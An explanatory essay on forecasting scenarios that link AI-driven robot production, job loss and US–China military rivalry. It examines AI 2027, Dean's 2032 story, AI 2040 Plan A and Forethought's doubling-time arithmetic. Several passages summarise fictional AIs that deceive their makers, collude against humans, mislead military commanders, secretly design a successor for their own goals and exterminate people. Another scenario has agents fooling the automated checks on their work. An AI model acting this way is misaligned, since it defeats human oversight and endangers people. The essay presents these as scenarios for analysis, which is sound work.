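# How AI scenarios link robot production, job loss and military escalation

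## The three links and the terms needed to follow them

Researchers, forecasters and government planners have written detailed accounts of how advanced AI could change the physical economy. In several of them, AI-directed machines take over the work of factories, mines and building sites, including making more such machines. People lose their jobs, and rival states use the new industry to make weapons. A well-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It is a story with dated events about a race between the United States and China towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

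The argument depends on three quantities: robots and factories, people in paid work, and weapons. Economists call such quantities stocks, meaning amounts that could be counted on a given day. A change in one stock alters the others, and a feedback loop forms when a chain of these effects comes back to the stock that changed first. A strengthening loop enlarges the original change, as when interest is added to savings and earns more interest. A restraining loop shrinks the original change, as when buyers drive up a price and the higher price puts some of them off. The robot economy is the part of the economy in which machines directed by AI do the work, including making more machines. It would contain both kinds of loop, and its growth would depend on their relative strength.

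Little about these links is settled. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK's Government Office for Science names the six uncertainties it considers most influential for the future of AI. One is whether AI will complement or replace human labour. Another is how far nations will cooperate, and whether competition and militarisation will worsen conflict.

### Robots that build robots

Industrial machines have been strong and precise enough for skilled physical work for more than half a century, but a person has had to program every motion in advance or steer the machine by remote control. AI that can do human cognitive work could supply that control cheaply, so Binder (2026) expects in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that general-purpose robots will become worth building in large numbers.

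Once robots can do the physical work of making machines, they can make more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough note, describes an array of factories and machines that make parts for one another and together reproduce the whole array. No single robot has to assemble a copy of itself. The array includes robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes as well as humanoids. The loop strengthens itself because a larger array builds the next addition sooner. Forethought calls the resulting fast, compounding growth in physical production an industrial explosion.

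The same loop exists today in a weaker form, since machine tools already make machine tools. In Binder's account, it is held back because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubled its factories next year would have no one to staff the new ones. Robots that could staff them would remove that limit. Critics mostly accept this logic but dispute whether AI will become capable enough, whether some tasks will stay with humans and slow down the rest, how long firms will take to adopt a working technology, and whether governments will allow it.

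People on both sides of this dispute measure pace by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. One robot factory becomes eight after three doublings, which takes three years if each doubling takes one year and sixty years if each takes twenty. For steady growth of a few per cent a year, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years.

By that rule, the world economy now doubles about every 20 years. It grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, according to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) *World Economic Outlook Update, January 2025*, a rate that doubles it in 19 years. It grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the IMF expects 3.1% for 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026); those rates would double it in 20 and about 23 years. Average growth since 1900 has been similar, at about 3% a year,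 according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Davidson reserves "explosive growth" for 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years.

Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double roughly every year. The present world economy's doubling time of 20 years is measured slightly differently. The IMF counts the inflation-adjusted value of everything people buy and sell, while Binder counts physical output such as steel, electricity and machines. Binder does not convert this output into gross domestic product (GDP), because goods that machines make in vast numbers would also become very cheap. An economy could double its tonnage of machinery in a year while its measured GDP rose by much less, but physical output is the more useful measure for weapons.

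The robot economy's doubling time also depends on what its owners do with its output. The reinvestment share is the part of net output (what remains after replacing worn-out machines and buildings) that goes into new productive capacity rather than consumption or weapons. Binder reports that people now consume about four-fifths of output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Fewer than ten of every 100 units of output add to capacity, so the reinvestment share is at most about 11%. Binder's one-year doubling assumes that almost everything is reinvested. If half of output is reinvested, the economy doubles in 20 months in the same calculation, still more than ten times as fast as the present economy does.

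### Paid work, wages and spending

Robots that can staff a factory can also replace the people who staff it now. Displacement means that people lose tasks or jobs because machines now do them. It doesn't always cause unemployment. A bookkeeper whose software takes over invoicing has lost a task but may keep the job. Wide use of AI also doesn't imply displacement on the same scale, which is why the Government Office for Science treated the two as separate uncertainties in its 2026 scenarios. Headline figures often combine them. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, said in October 2026 that AI would over time affect around 40% of jobs worldwide. As quoted by ABC News, that figure includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates.

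Displacement can change the labour share, which is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Labor share of output has declined since 1947* (2017), calculates its version by dividing workers' compensation by output over the same period. Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays its workers 60. If robots raise output to 200 and pay rises to 80, the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, yet workers can buy a third more than before. If pay instead falls to 40, the share drops to 20% and workers are poorer even though output has doubled. Economists disagree about which of these cases full automation would resemble, and the answer may change as robots multiply.

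The labour share has already been falling slowly, for reasons that go well beyond AI. The American figure fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, which listed weaker unions and globalisation among the long-run causes. *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (UN News, 2024) reports an International Labour Organization (ILO) finding that, worldwide, labour income rose by 53% between 2004 and 2024 while output per hour rose by 58%. If both figures are per hour of work, the labour share fell by about 3% of its starting level over those twenty years, which is slow compared with the changes in the AI scenarios.

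The labor share depends on how it is defined, so comparisons between sources need care. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, counts only what employers pay in wages and benefits, which came to 50.4% of US income in that same quarter of 2026. It cautions against treating the rest as income from capital. The ILO's international series also includes the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their own work, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains.

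Job loss can both speed up and slow down robot production. A firm that replaces workers saves their wages, and if it spends the savings on more machines, the robot economy grows faster. But when workers' incomes fall, they buy less, so firms have less reason to build factories to supply them, and a government that relies on taxing wages has less to spend on roads, benefits or weapons. How much this would slow robot production is debatable. Owners of robots could buy what workers no longer can, governments could tax profits and pay people directly, and factories that mostly sell machinery to other factories depend little on consumer spending.

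The timing of job loss is also uncertain. Binder and Forethought both expect very fast growth eventually, but they describe an early period in which more people may do physical work, because building robots and factories requires human workers until the robots exist. Office workers could be displaced well before construction workers.

People who lose their jobs, or fear losing them, may also press governments to restrict robots. Binder agrees that regulations would slow the build-out but doubts that they could stop it, because production and its profits would move to a neighbouring state or a rival country. This reply depends on rivalry between governments, which belongs to the part of the argument about weapons.

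### Weapons and rivals

Factories can make drones and shells as well as robots, and a state with a larger industrial base can make more of them. Under ordinary growth, a small head start matters little. If two otherwise equal economies double every 20 years, a two-year head start makes one about 7% larger. If they double every year, the same head start makes it four times as large. Forethought concludes that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the leading nation a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that a rival can neither resist nor deter the leader. Whether greater output would bring that much power is contestable, because weapons take time to design and deploy, and a rival with nuclear weapons may be able to deter a much richer state.

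Weapons production by itself slows the growth of the robot economy, because shells can't make more shells and every unit of output that goes into the arsenal lowers the reinvestment share. Fear of a rival's arsenal, however, encourages growth. A government that expects its rival to automate has a reason to build robots and factories sooner and to relax rules that stand in the way, and the rival sees this and does the same. Binder expects such competition to push countries and companies to reinvest most of what their machines produce.

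Rivalry therefore gives a government reasons to spend the same output on both more factories and stronger defences. With a one-year doubling time, a state that puts everything into factories for three years ends with eight times its starting capacity and could then out-build almost anyone. But it adds nothing to its defences during those years, and a frightened neighbour might attack before the factories switch to making weapons. Production data cannot show how states would choose, or whether they might agree on limits instead, because those decisions are political.

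The links fit together as follows. "Strengthens" means that the link leads to more robots and factories, and "restrains" that it leads to fewer.

| Link | Effect on robot production | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Robots make more robots and factories | Strengthens | How short the doubling time could become, and what would hold it up |
| Robots replace workers, and firms invest the saved wages | Strengthens | How many people lose work, and how much of the saving goes into machines |
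| Displaced workers spend less and pay less tax | Restrains | Whether owners, governments or other firms would fill the gap |
| Voters and governments restrict robots | Restrains | Whether one country could hold out while others build |
| Factories make weapons in place of machines | Restrains | How much output states would divert, and how soon |
| Fear of a rival's weapons raises investment in robots | Strengthens | Whether states would answer a threat by building or by bargaining |

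Another link connects automated weapons to citizens' political influence. A government with an automated arsenal needs few workers to build it and few soldiers to use it. Because that government depends less on its citizens, it may have less reason to listen to them.

### Scenarios, models and forecasts

Much of the writing on these loops is scenario analysis, a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, written to test how a set of assumptions fits together. Climate research has long used scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible picture of the future with no likelihood attached. An exploratory scenario projects known processes forward, while a normative one starts from a chosen future and describes the actions that might bring it about or prevent it.

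The Government Office for Science uses the term in nearly this sense. It gives no probabilities for its five scenarios, and it leaves out any response by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. *AI 2027*, by contrast, presents its story as a best guess, aims for predictive accuracy and says that it is not recommending the events it describes. Other writers do use scenarios to recommend something, so a reader cannot tell from the word "scenario" alone whether a text is meant as a policy test, a forecast or a recommendation.

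An economic model is narrower than a scenario. It links a few quantities through equations or accounts, so anyone can change an input and see how the result changes. Binder's calculation, for example, starts from a 2017 input-output table, an official record of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. It gives a growth rate for an economy that is already automated, but not the year in which capable AI arrives or a government's reaction to a rival's new factories. A scenario can include such events and follow them through all three stocks, but no arithmetic guarantees that each step follows from the one before.

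A probability forecast attaches a number to a defined event, such as a 30% chance that the world's stock of robots doubles within a single year before 2040. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all five happening is about 33%. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the story's AI ends up with, and said that any specific answer would be unlikely.

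The numerical forecasts behind *AI 2027* are in separate supplements and are less precise than the dated narrative suggests. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought that the progress described during 2027, from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that outperforms all humans, could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. A missed date therefore counts against their timing, but it doesn't settle whether robots would shrink the tax base or whether a state that fell behind would respond by building its own factories.

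## Published scenarios and the numbers in them

Three of the most detailed scenarios come from one small group. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote their text to make it more engaging. Later that year, Dean alone wrote a scenario with slower progress. In July 2026 all four, with two colleagues, published a plan for how governments should handle the same technology. Because the authors overlap, agreement between these scenarios is weak evidence that they are right. Their disagreements are more useful because they show which numbers can change a great deal while the authors' basic view of AI stays the same.

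### An arms race that builds robots

*AI 2027* has two endings, which split in October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, then has an AI that appears to be deceiving its makers. A committee of company managers and officials votes on whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China's leader offers large concessions in November in return for a pause, but the US president refuses because America is winning. By December, OpenBrain has a superintelligence called Agent-5.

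Job loss starts gradually in AI 2027. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil in late 2026, and by July 2027 firms have almost stopped hiring programmers. The wider losses come in mid-2028, after OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. AI 2027 gives no unemployment rate. It assumes, without a supporting calculation, that output and tax revenue grow so fast that politicians can be generous to people without work, and that lost wages never leave firms short of customers or the government short of money.

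Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is using its AI to develop new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and a nuclear first strike, and promises matching weapons within a few months. In Beijing, the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America. To arm faster, both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the usual rules do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Job loss speeds up robot production because displaced workers come to build the factories for very high pay. Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

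The zones make some consumer goods and some weapons, but most of their new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month. Without trade, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. The scenario also describes economic growth as accelerating by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about thirtyfold. That would take growth from 3% a year to more than 90%, which fits the doubling time.

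The scenario is less exact about the reinvestment share, giving it only as "most", which could mean anything above half. Binder's economy took 20 months to double when it reinvested exactly half, so doubling within a year would need a much higher share or better machines than today's. The authors expect superintelligence to design better machines.

In 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the small ones, and new nuclear missiles and interceptors. They then agree to stop the arms buildup and replace their AIs with a single successor, which the old AIs have secretly designed to serve the AIs' own goals. By the end of the year most people either live on a generous basic income or pretend to work. In 2030 the robot economy fills its zones and large parts of the ocean, and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons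 to make room.

The arms race in this ending depends partly on deception, since the two AIs have agreed to support each other against the humans. An arms race also happens in the slowdown ending, even though the deception on the American side is removed. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts off the suspect AI and trains more transparent successors. In February 2028 the president rejects a compromise with China and decides to outcompete it. Both countries announce special economic zones, and the United States reaches superintelligence in April.

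The slowdown in this ending applies to AI research, so it doesn't delay the robots. OpenBrain starts converting a tenth of America's car factories and expects to make a million machines a month by mid-2028, about six months sooner than in the race ending. These machines include humanoids, vehicles and assembly-line equipment. The Pentagon gets the robots first, and there are too few to take everyone's job. Factories hire extra shifts of people, and AI tells each worker what to do.

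By May 2028, both American parties have promised a basic income to anyone who loses a job. The deal in July slows the arms build-up but does not limit robot production, and the number of robots and factories keeps growing exponentially through October. By 2029, people can see that almost all public revenue will soon come from taxing the AI companies, or perhaps from nationalising them.

### Robots before superintelligence

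Both endings of *AI 2027* put the robot boom after superintelligence. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025), China has 200 million robots in 2032 and makes 100 million a year, and the United States has 40 million, before anyone has built a superintelligence. China actually had about 2 million industrial robots in 2024 and was installing 300,000 a year. Dean's figures imply that the Chinese stock doubles every 14 months for eight years and that annual production doubles slightly faster than once a year. In *AI 2027* it takes a superintelligence to reach that pace. If that scenario's output of a million robots a month in December 2028 doubled every year, it would reach 96 million a year by the end of 2031, close to what Dean gives China alone in 2032.

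Much of the increase comes from falling prices. A Chinese robot costs about $20,000 in 2024 and $2,000 in 2032, so a stock worth ten times as much contains a hundred times as many machines. America spends the same amount but pays $10,000 for each robot. Almost all robots in 2024 repeat programmed motions on factory floors. In 2032, most can do simple manual work, many work in construction and installation, and about a tenth are in people's homes.

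Meanwhile, the world economy grows by an average of only 6% a year. Dean's robots can multiply this fast without the whole economy growing at the same rate because they are still a tiny part of it. China's stock of robots is worth $400 billion, while the world produces $180 trillion a year.

Unlike *AI 2027*, the story gives figures for job loss. By 2028 AI does more than 10% of the tasks in the 2024 economy, but American unemployment has risen only from 4% to 5%. About 8% of Americans have lost a job because of AI over four years, and many of them now do lower-paid work. About 5% have found a job in a new AI-driven industry, such as building data centres. By 2032 AI does around half of the 2024 tasks, unemployment is 10%, and the share of adults working or looking for work has fallen from 62% to 55%.

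The employment figures contain a mistake. With participation at 55% and unemployment at 10%, Dean concludes that 45% of working-age Americans have a job. But the unemployment rate is a percentage of only the people working or looking for work, so employment is 90% of 55%, or 49.5%. Dean appears to have subtracted one rate from the other, both here and for 2028, where the stated 55% should be 57%. With the correction, employment falls by 10 percentage points between 2025 and 2032 instead of 13.

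In one scenario, politicians respond to job loss before robots have taken over most work. The Democratic candidate in 2032 proposes a basic income and heavy taxes on AI products. The Republican wins and makes it harder for firms to replace people with AI.

The story then splits according to how quickly AI improves. In the fast branch, an American company reaches superintelligence within months and eventually loses control of it, and the number of robots hardly affects the outcome. In the slow branch, superintelligence takes long enough for China to exploit its industrial lead by using robots to build and run chip factories. By 2034, China can produce computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, for $500, while American companies pay $2,500.

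In one published scenario, the United States and China sabotage each other's AI companies. China blockades Taiwan, which cuts America's supply of new chips by 40%, and the United States attacks Chinese data centres with smuggled drones and robots. China still gets superintelligence first and puts it in charge of nearly a billion robots. The numbers of robots and drones now double every month. Chinese air defences become strong enough to stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders. Military writers dispute whether an industrial lead could force a surrender.

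A one-month doubling time is much shorter than the one-year doubling time in *AI 2027*, which Dean co-wrote. Dean attributes the speed to new mining techniques and discoveries in materials science and physics, but offers no calculation. At that rate, a billion robots would become about four trillion in a year.

Dean wrote the story on three Sundays, calls it "not very well-researched" and has since corrected parts of it. The story gives China five times as many robots as America, but Dean now expects four to ten times as many. Dean also expects China to take longer to master lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. The pace in the story was a median guess, which Dean now puts nearer the 30th percentile. The new robot estimate could strengthen China's position in the slow branch, but slower progress in lithography weakens it, because the plan depends on cheap Chinese chips.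 Dean no longer thinks that AI-generated video worlds will be the main source of training data for robots, and now finds purpose-built simulations, recordings of people doing physical work and warehouses full of practising robots more plausible.

### A negotiated ceiling on robots

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the organisation behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, recommends a course of action. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists the scenario's authors as Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

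Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a plan in which the world limits how fast anyone can deploy new computing power and robots. Governments auction permits for the capacity allowed and use the money to pay every citizen a dividend. The plan restricts robots as well as weapons, unlike the treaty in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, which restricts weapons but lets robots multiply.

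Even so, the economy grows extremely fast under the plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts GDP growth at about 85% by 2032–33, which would double the economy in less than 14 months. Nations cap growth at one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote that has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s. (The quoted text says "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader flags as a slip.) Growing 200-fold in ten years means doubling about every 16 months on average, while doubling every year would give roughly 1,000-fold growth. The plan's recommended cap for a whole economy is about the growth rate that the same authors gave the robot economy during an arms race.

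*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, compared with about half of adults in Dean's scenario for 2032. The Citizen's Dividend replaces lost wages, and the footnote puts the rise in the average person's real wealth at about 200-fold. The limit on robots therefore serves to control the pace and share the proceeds, and does little to preserve employment.

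The plan is meant to weaken the arms race by making it hard to gain a secret lead. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describe roughly a decade of slower, transparent development in place of the race. Buteau reports that under the plan AI research becomes public and inspectors monitor data centres to check that nobody is secretly training a stronger model. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which adapts the idea of nuclear deterrence by making computing power the target.

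Its authors put the chance of this plan, or something like it, happening at only 5–20%. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo would still put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. The political assumptions are deliberately favourable. In the story, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. One reader of the announcement objected that an American government alarmed enough to make such a deal would probably take over the AI companies rather than leave them in private hands. The 8% figure is best read as an estimate of what would happen if a demanding policy succeeded, not of how likely such low employment is.

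The table gives the main figures for the two endings of *AI 2027*, the slow branch of Dean's story and Plan A.

| Scenario | Superintelligence | Robots | Growth | Paid work | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | December 2027 | A million a month by the end of 2028 | Robot economy doubles in about a year or less | No employment rate; basic income by late 2029 | Build-up in 2028, deal in 2029 |
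| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2028 | A million a month expected by mid-2028 | Exponential, with no stated rate | No employment rate; both parties promise a basic income in May 2028 | Build-up from early 2028, deal in July 2028 |
| Dean, slow branch | Mid-2030s | 200 million in China and 40 million in the US in 2032; nearly a billion in China later | World economy grows 6% a year to 2032; robots later double monthly | 10% unemployment and 49.5% employment in the US in 2032 (corrected) | Sabotage and drone attacks, then US surrender |
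| AI Futures Project, Plan A | 2040 | Negotiated limits on new robots | About 85% a year by 2032–33, with a ceiling of one doubling a year | 8% of Americans in 2036–37; Citizen's Dividend | US–China agreement with monitoring |

### Slower accounts

Other writers expect AI to improve more slowly, or expect the economy to take longer to absorb it. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems. In the slow scenario called The Plateau, developers run short of useful training data. By 2026 their models are smarter but still make basic reasoning errors, and AI agents learn to fool the automated checks on their work instead of learning to do it well. If such a stall lasted, no AI would be good enough to direct robots, so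 the argument about robots would fail at its first step.

That premise is already out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. But CFG gives another reason for slow change that does not depend on weak models. For anything beyond simple uses such as writing and translation, a firm has to customise the AI, review its security and train staff. Better models may shorten that work but do not remove it. CFG also describes investors losing interest in ever-larger AI projects when the promised economic transformation fails to appear, so slow adoption could also slow AI development.

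*A History of the Future 2025-2040* is a three-part story with a longer timetable than *AI 2027*. One commenter understood its author to expect that AI will do practically all cognitive work without human help by around 2030, two or three years later than in *AI 2027*. The story then continues for another ten years, whereas less than three years pass between superintelligence and human extinction in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The commenter wanted governments and large companies to start planning at once, perhaps through the United Nations, for what will happen to most people when AI can do their work. A decade would give such planning time to affect wages and taxes, but the race ending leaves time for little more than emergency payments.

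### How the authors made *AI 2027*, and its record so far

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis in the roles of governments and companies. More than 100 people commented on the text, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

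Exercises and reviewers can catch a decision that no real government would make, but they are much less suited to estimating how many robots a converted car factory could produce. The authors consider their forecast better grounded up to 2026, where they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI in the scenario speeds up its own development, which makes the trends far less predictable. Every figure for robot production comes from this later period.

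The usual objection to such a scenario is that its detail makes it seem more likely than it is, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The special economic zones, the warnings from rival AIs and the 2029 deal all make *AI 2027* more vivid but less likely to come true in full.

The authors accept that they are describing one of many possible futures, but reply that writing out the whole sequence makes them notice questions and connections that a general claim would hide. Concrete predictions also let other people judge, years later, who was right. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a workshop when work on *AI 2027* began, and their instructions, which Dean reproduces, tell the writer to aim for a story that seems at least as likely as any other with similar detail. A scenario can meet that standard even if it is very unlikely to come true in every detail.

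This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it gives little reason to trust a particular number in them. In *AI 2027*, the zones, the robots, the new weapons and the deal all follow from superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, so a delay would push them all back. Even if superintelligence arrived on time, each later step would still need its own evidence.

So far, people can check only the early steps. Kokotajlo wrote a less careful scenario in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. According to *AI 2027*, that scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted AI that reasons step by step in text, broad American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

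Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared AI 2027's predictions for its first year with what happened. They calculated how fast each measured quantity had moved as a percentage of the predicted pace. The overall figure was about 65%, and most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. By July 2026, further data had raised the figure to about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

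The grade depends on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories of prediction, a method they considered worse, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The authors' expected dates first moved later, then earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put that median at mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

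The largest change came in November. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Before this, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

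The new estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and a speed-up near 1.3 would remove much of the five-month lead. The estimate also differs from the earlier grade in what it measures, since Lifland and Kokotajlo tested a range of predictions for 2025, while METR estimated the pace of AI progress inside one company in late 2026.

Both results concern AI development, and faster research at a software company does not by itself produce motors, factories or electricity. The robot economy in *AI 2027* begins in 2028, so no one can check its central production figure of a million robots a month until the end of that year.

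## How fast an automated economy could reproduce itself

*AI 2027* gives its robot economy a doubling time of about a year. No such economy exists, but present-day production data can help assess that figure. Several writers have used such data to try to estimate how long today's factories would take to make a second set of factories if workers were no longer scarce. Their methods all build on the same short formula.

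### The growth formula

Let K stand for the economy's capital, meaning its machines, robots and buildings. Let Y stand for its yearly output, leaving out the parts and materials that firms use up along the way. The owners put a share s of that output into new capital, and each year a fraction d of the old capital wears out, a loss called depreciation. Capital therefore grows by sY − dK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate, g:

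g = s(Y/K) − d

The ratio Y/K is the yearly output of one unit of capital. If $100 of machinery makes $50 of new machinery a year, Y/K is 0.5. If the owners reinvest everything and 10% of the machinery wears out each year, the growth rate g is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by g, so the machinery doubles in about 1.7 years. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth rate is a rounded version of the same formula.

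The rate g is continuous, which means each new machine starts work at once and helps make more machines within the same year. A continuous rate of 0.4 adds 49% over a year, and a rate of 0.69 adds 100%.

The share s covers all output that goes into capital, including replacements for worn-out machines, while the reinvestment share r excludes replacements, so g = r(Y/K − d). The two formulas give the same growth rate when the owners reinvest everything, but otherwise the rates can differ widely. In the example above, the doubling time is 4.6 years if s is one half and 3.5 years if r is one half.

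If automated factories make other goods as well as new factories, their number grows more slowly but still grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy example in which automated factories could double their number in two years if they all made factories. If 75% make factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

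The formula gives steady growth only if Y/K stays constant as capital accumulates. Economists call this the AK model. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), identifies it as the basis of several projections of explosive growth, including Davidson's. The assumption of constant Y/K fails while the number of workers is fixed, but becomes reasonable once the economy can build machines to replace them. Everything below therefore depends on complete or nearly complete automation of the industries that make capital.

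### What today's factories produce

*AI 2027* reasons from today's car factories, which produce about their own weight in cars in under a year. It infers that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might also reproduce itself in under a year, as long as raw materials hold out. The comparison uses the ratio of output to capital (Y/K), measured in tonnes.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it understates the time needed for reproduction too much to serve as an estimate. The factory buys its steel, glass and electricity, and the calculation leaves out the weight of the plants that produce them. Reproducing the factory would also require precision machine tools, and a tonne of these may take far more work to make than a tonne of car.

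Forethought measures the same ratio in dollars for all of American manufacturing. By its figures, the sector used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services). Forethought mistakenly prints both amounts in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio. Manufacturing value added in 2022 was $2.650 trillion according to Commerce Department data reproduced by Opportimes (2026), and $2.281 trillion at 2017 prices according to FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026). All private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion, so $5.4 trillion, a fifth of that, is plausible for manufacturing.

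Existing factories would need about two years to produce their own value in new capital (a capital stock, K, of 5.4 divided by annual output, Y, of 2.6). But factories finished in the first year could add to production in the second. With continuous reinvestment, capital would grow at a rate of Y/K, or 0.48 per year, and double in 1.4 years. If 10% of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take 1.8 years.

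Forethought adjusts its two-year figure in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though very ambitious projects have taken less. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, which the simple ratio leaves out. Forethought expects robots to cost less than workers, and thinks that running factories day and night will more than offset the cost of the robots. It also thinks AI could manage machines and robots much better than people do, which might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. After these adjustments, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year or less.

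The last adjustment has the largest effect and the least support. Forethought bases it on differences between average and outstanding workers and firms, which it takes as a guide to what AI management could achieve everywhere. By that reasoning the gain could be sixfold, but Forethought used a smaller figure because new factories are hard to build quickly. Without this adjustment, its method gives a doubling time of about two years.

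Value added includes employees' pay as well as profits and taxes. If workers still received half of the $2.6 trillion and spent it on food and rent, only $1.3 trillion would be available for new capital, and doubling would take 2.9 years even if no capital wore out. Full automation frees the workers' half for investment, minus the cost of the robots.

Much of manufacturing, such as making breakfast cereal, also adds to the sector's value added without producing capital. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing* puts nondurable goods such as food, fuel and chemicals at $1.47 trillion of the sector's $3.17 trillion of value added in the second quarter of 2026, at an annual rate. An average over all manufacturing may therefore be too high or too low for the industries that build machines, and it leaves out the mines, power stations and construction firms that those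 industries need.

### How soon a robot repays its cost

Forethought's second estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and Forethought doubles this, assuming AI would direct the robot to work as well as the most productive people. The robot's labour would then be worth $240,000 a year. Current models cost between $30,000 and $150,000, and a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

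A robot would repay its $100,000 price in five months, but Forethought gives two reasons why the number of robots would take longer than that to double. The first is that the price includes a charge for the factory that made the robot, which the manufacturer can spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, new factories have to repay their cost in one year, so the charge becomes ten times as large. The second is that the factories would have to be built in weeks, instead of the one or two years they take now.

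Both problems shrink if doubling takes longer. At two years, the factory charge is five times its present level, while the robot has earned 4.8 times its price (Forethought says six times the five-month earnings, which is slightly too high). The earnings still cover the full cost of a robot, because the factory is only part of that cost. Forethought therefore moves its estimate to between one and two years. It then halves that estimate to a year or less, assuming that human thinking and planning make up half the cost of building a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free.

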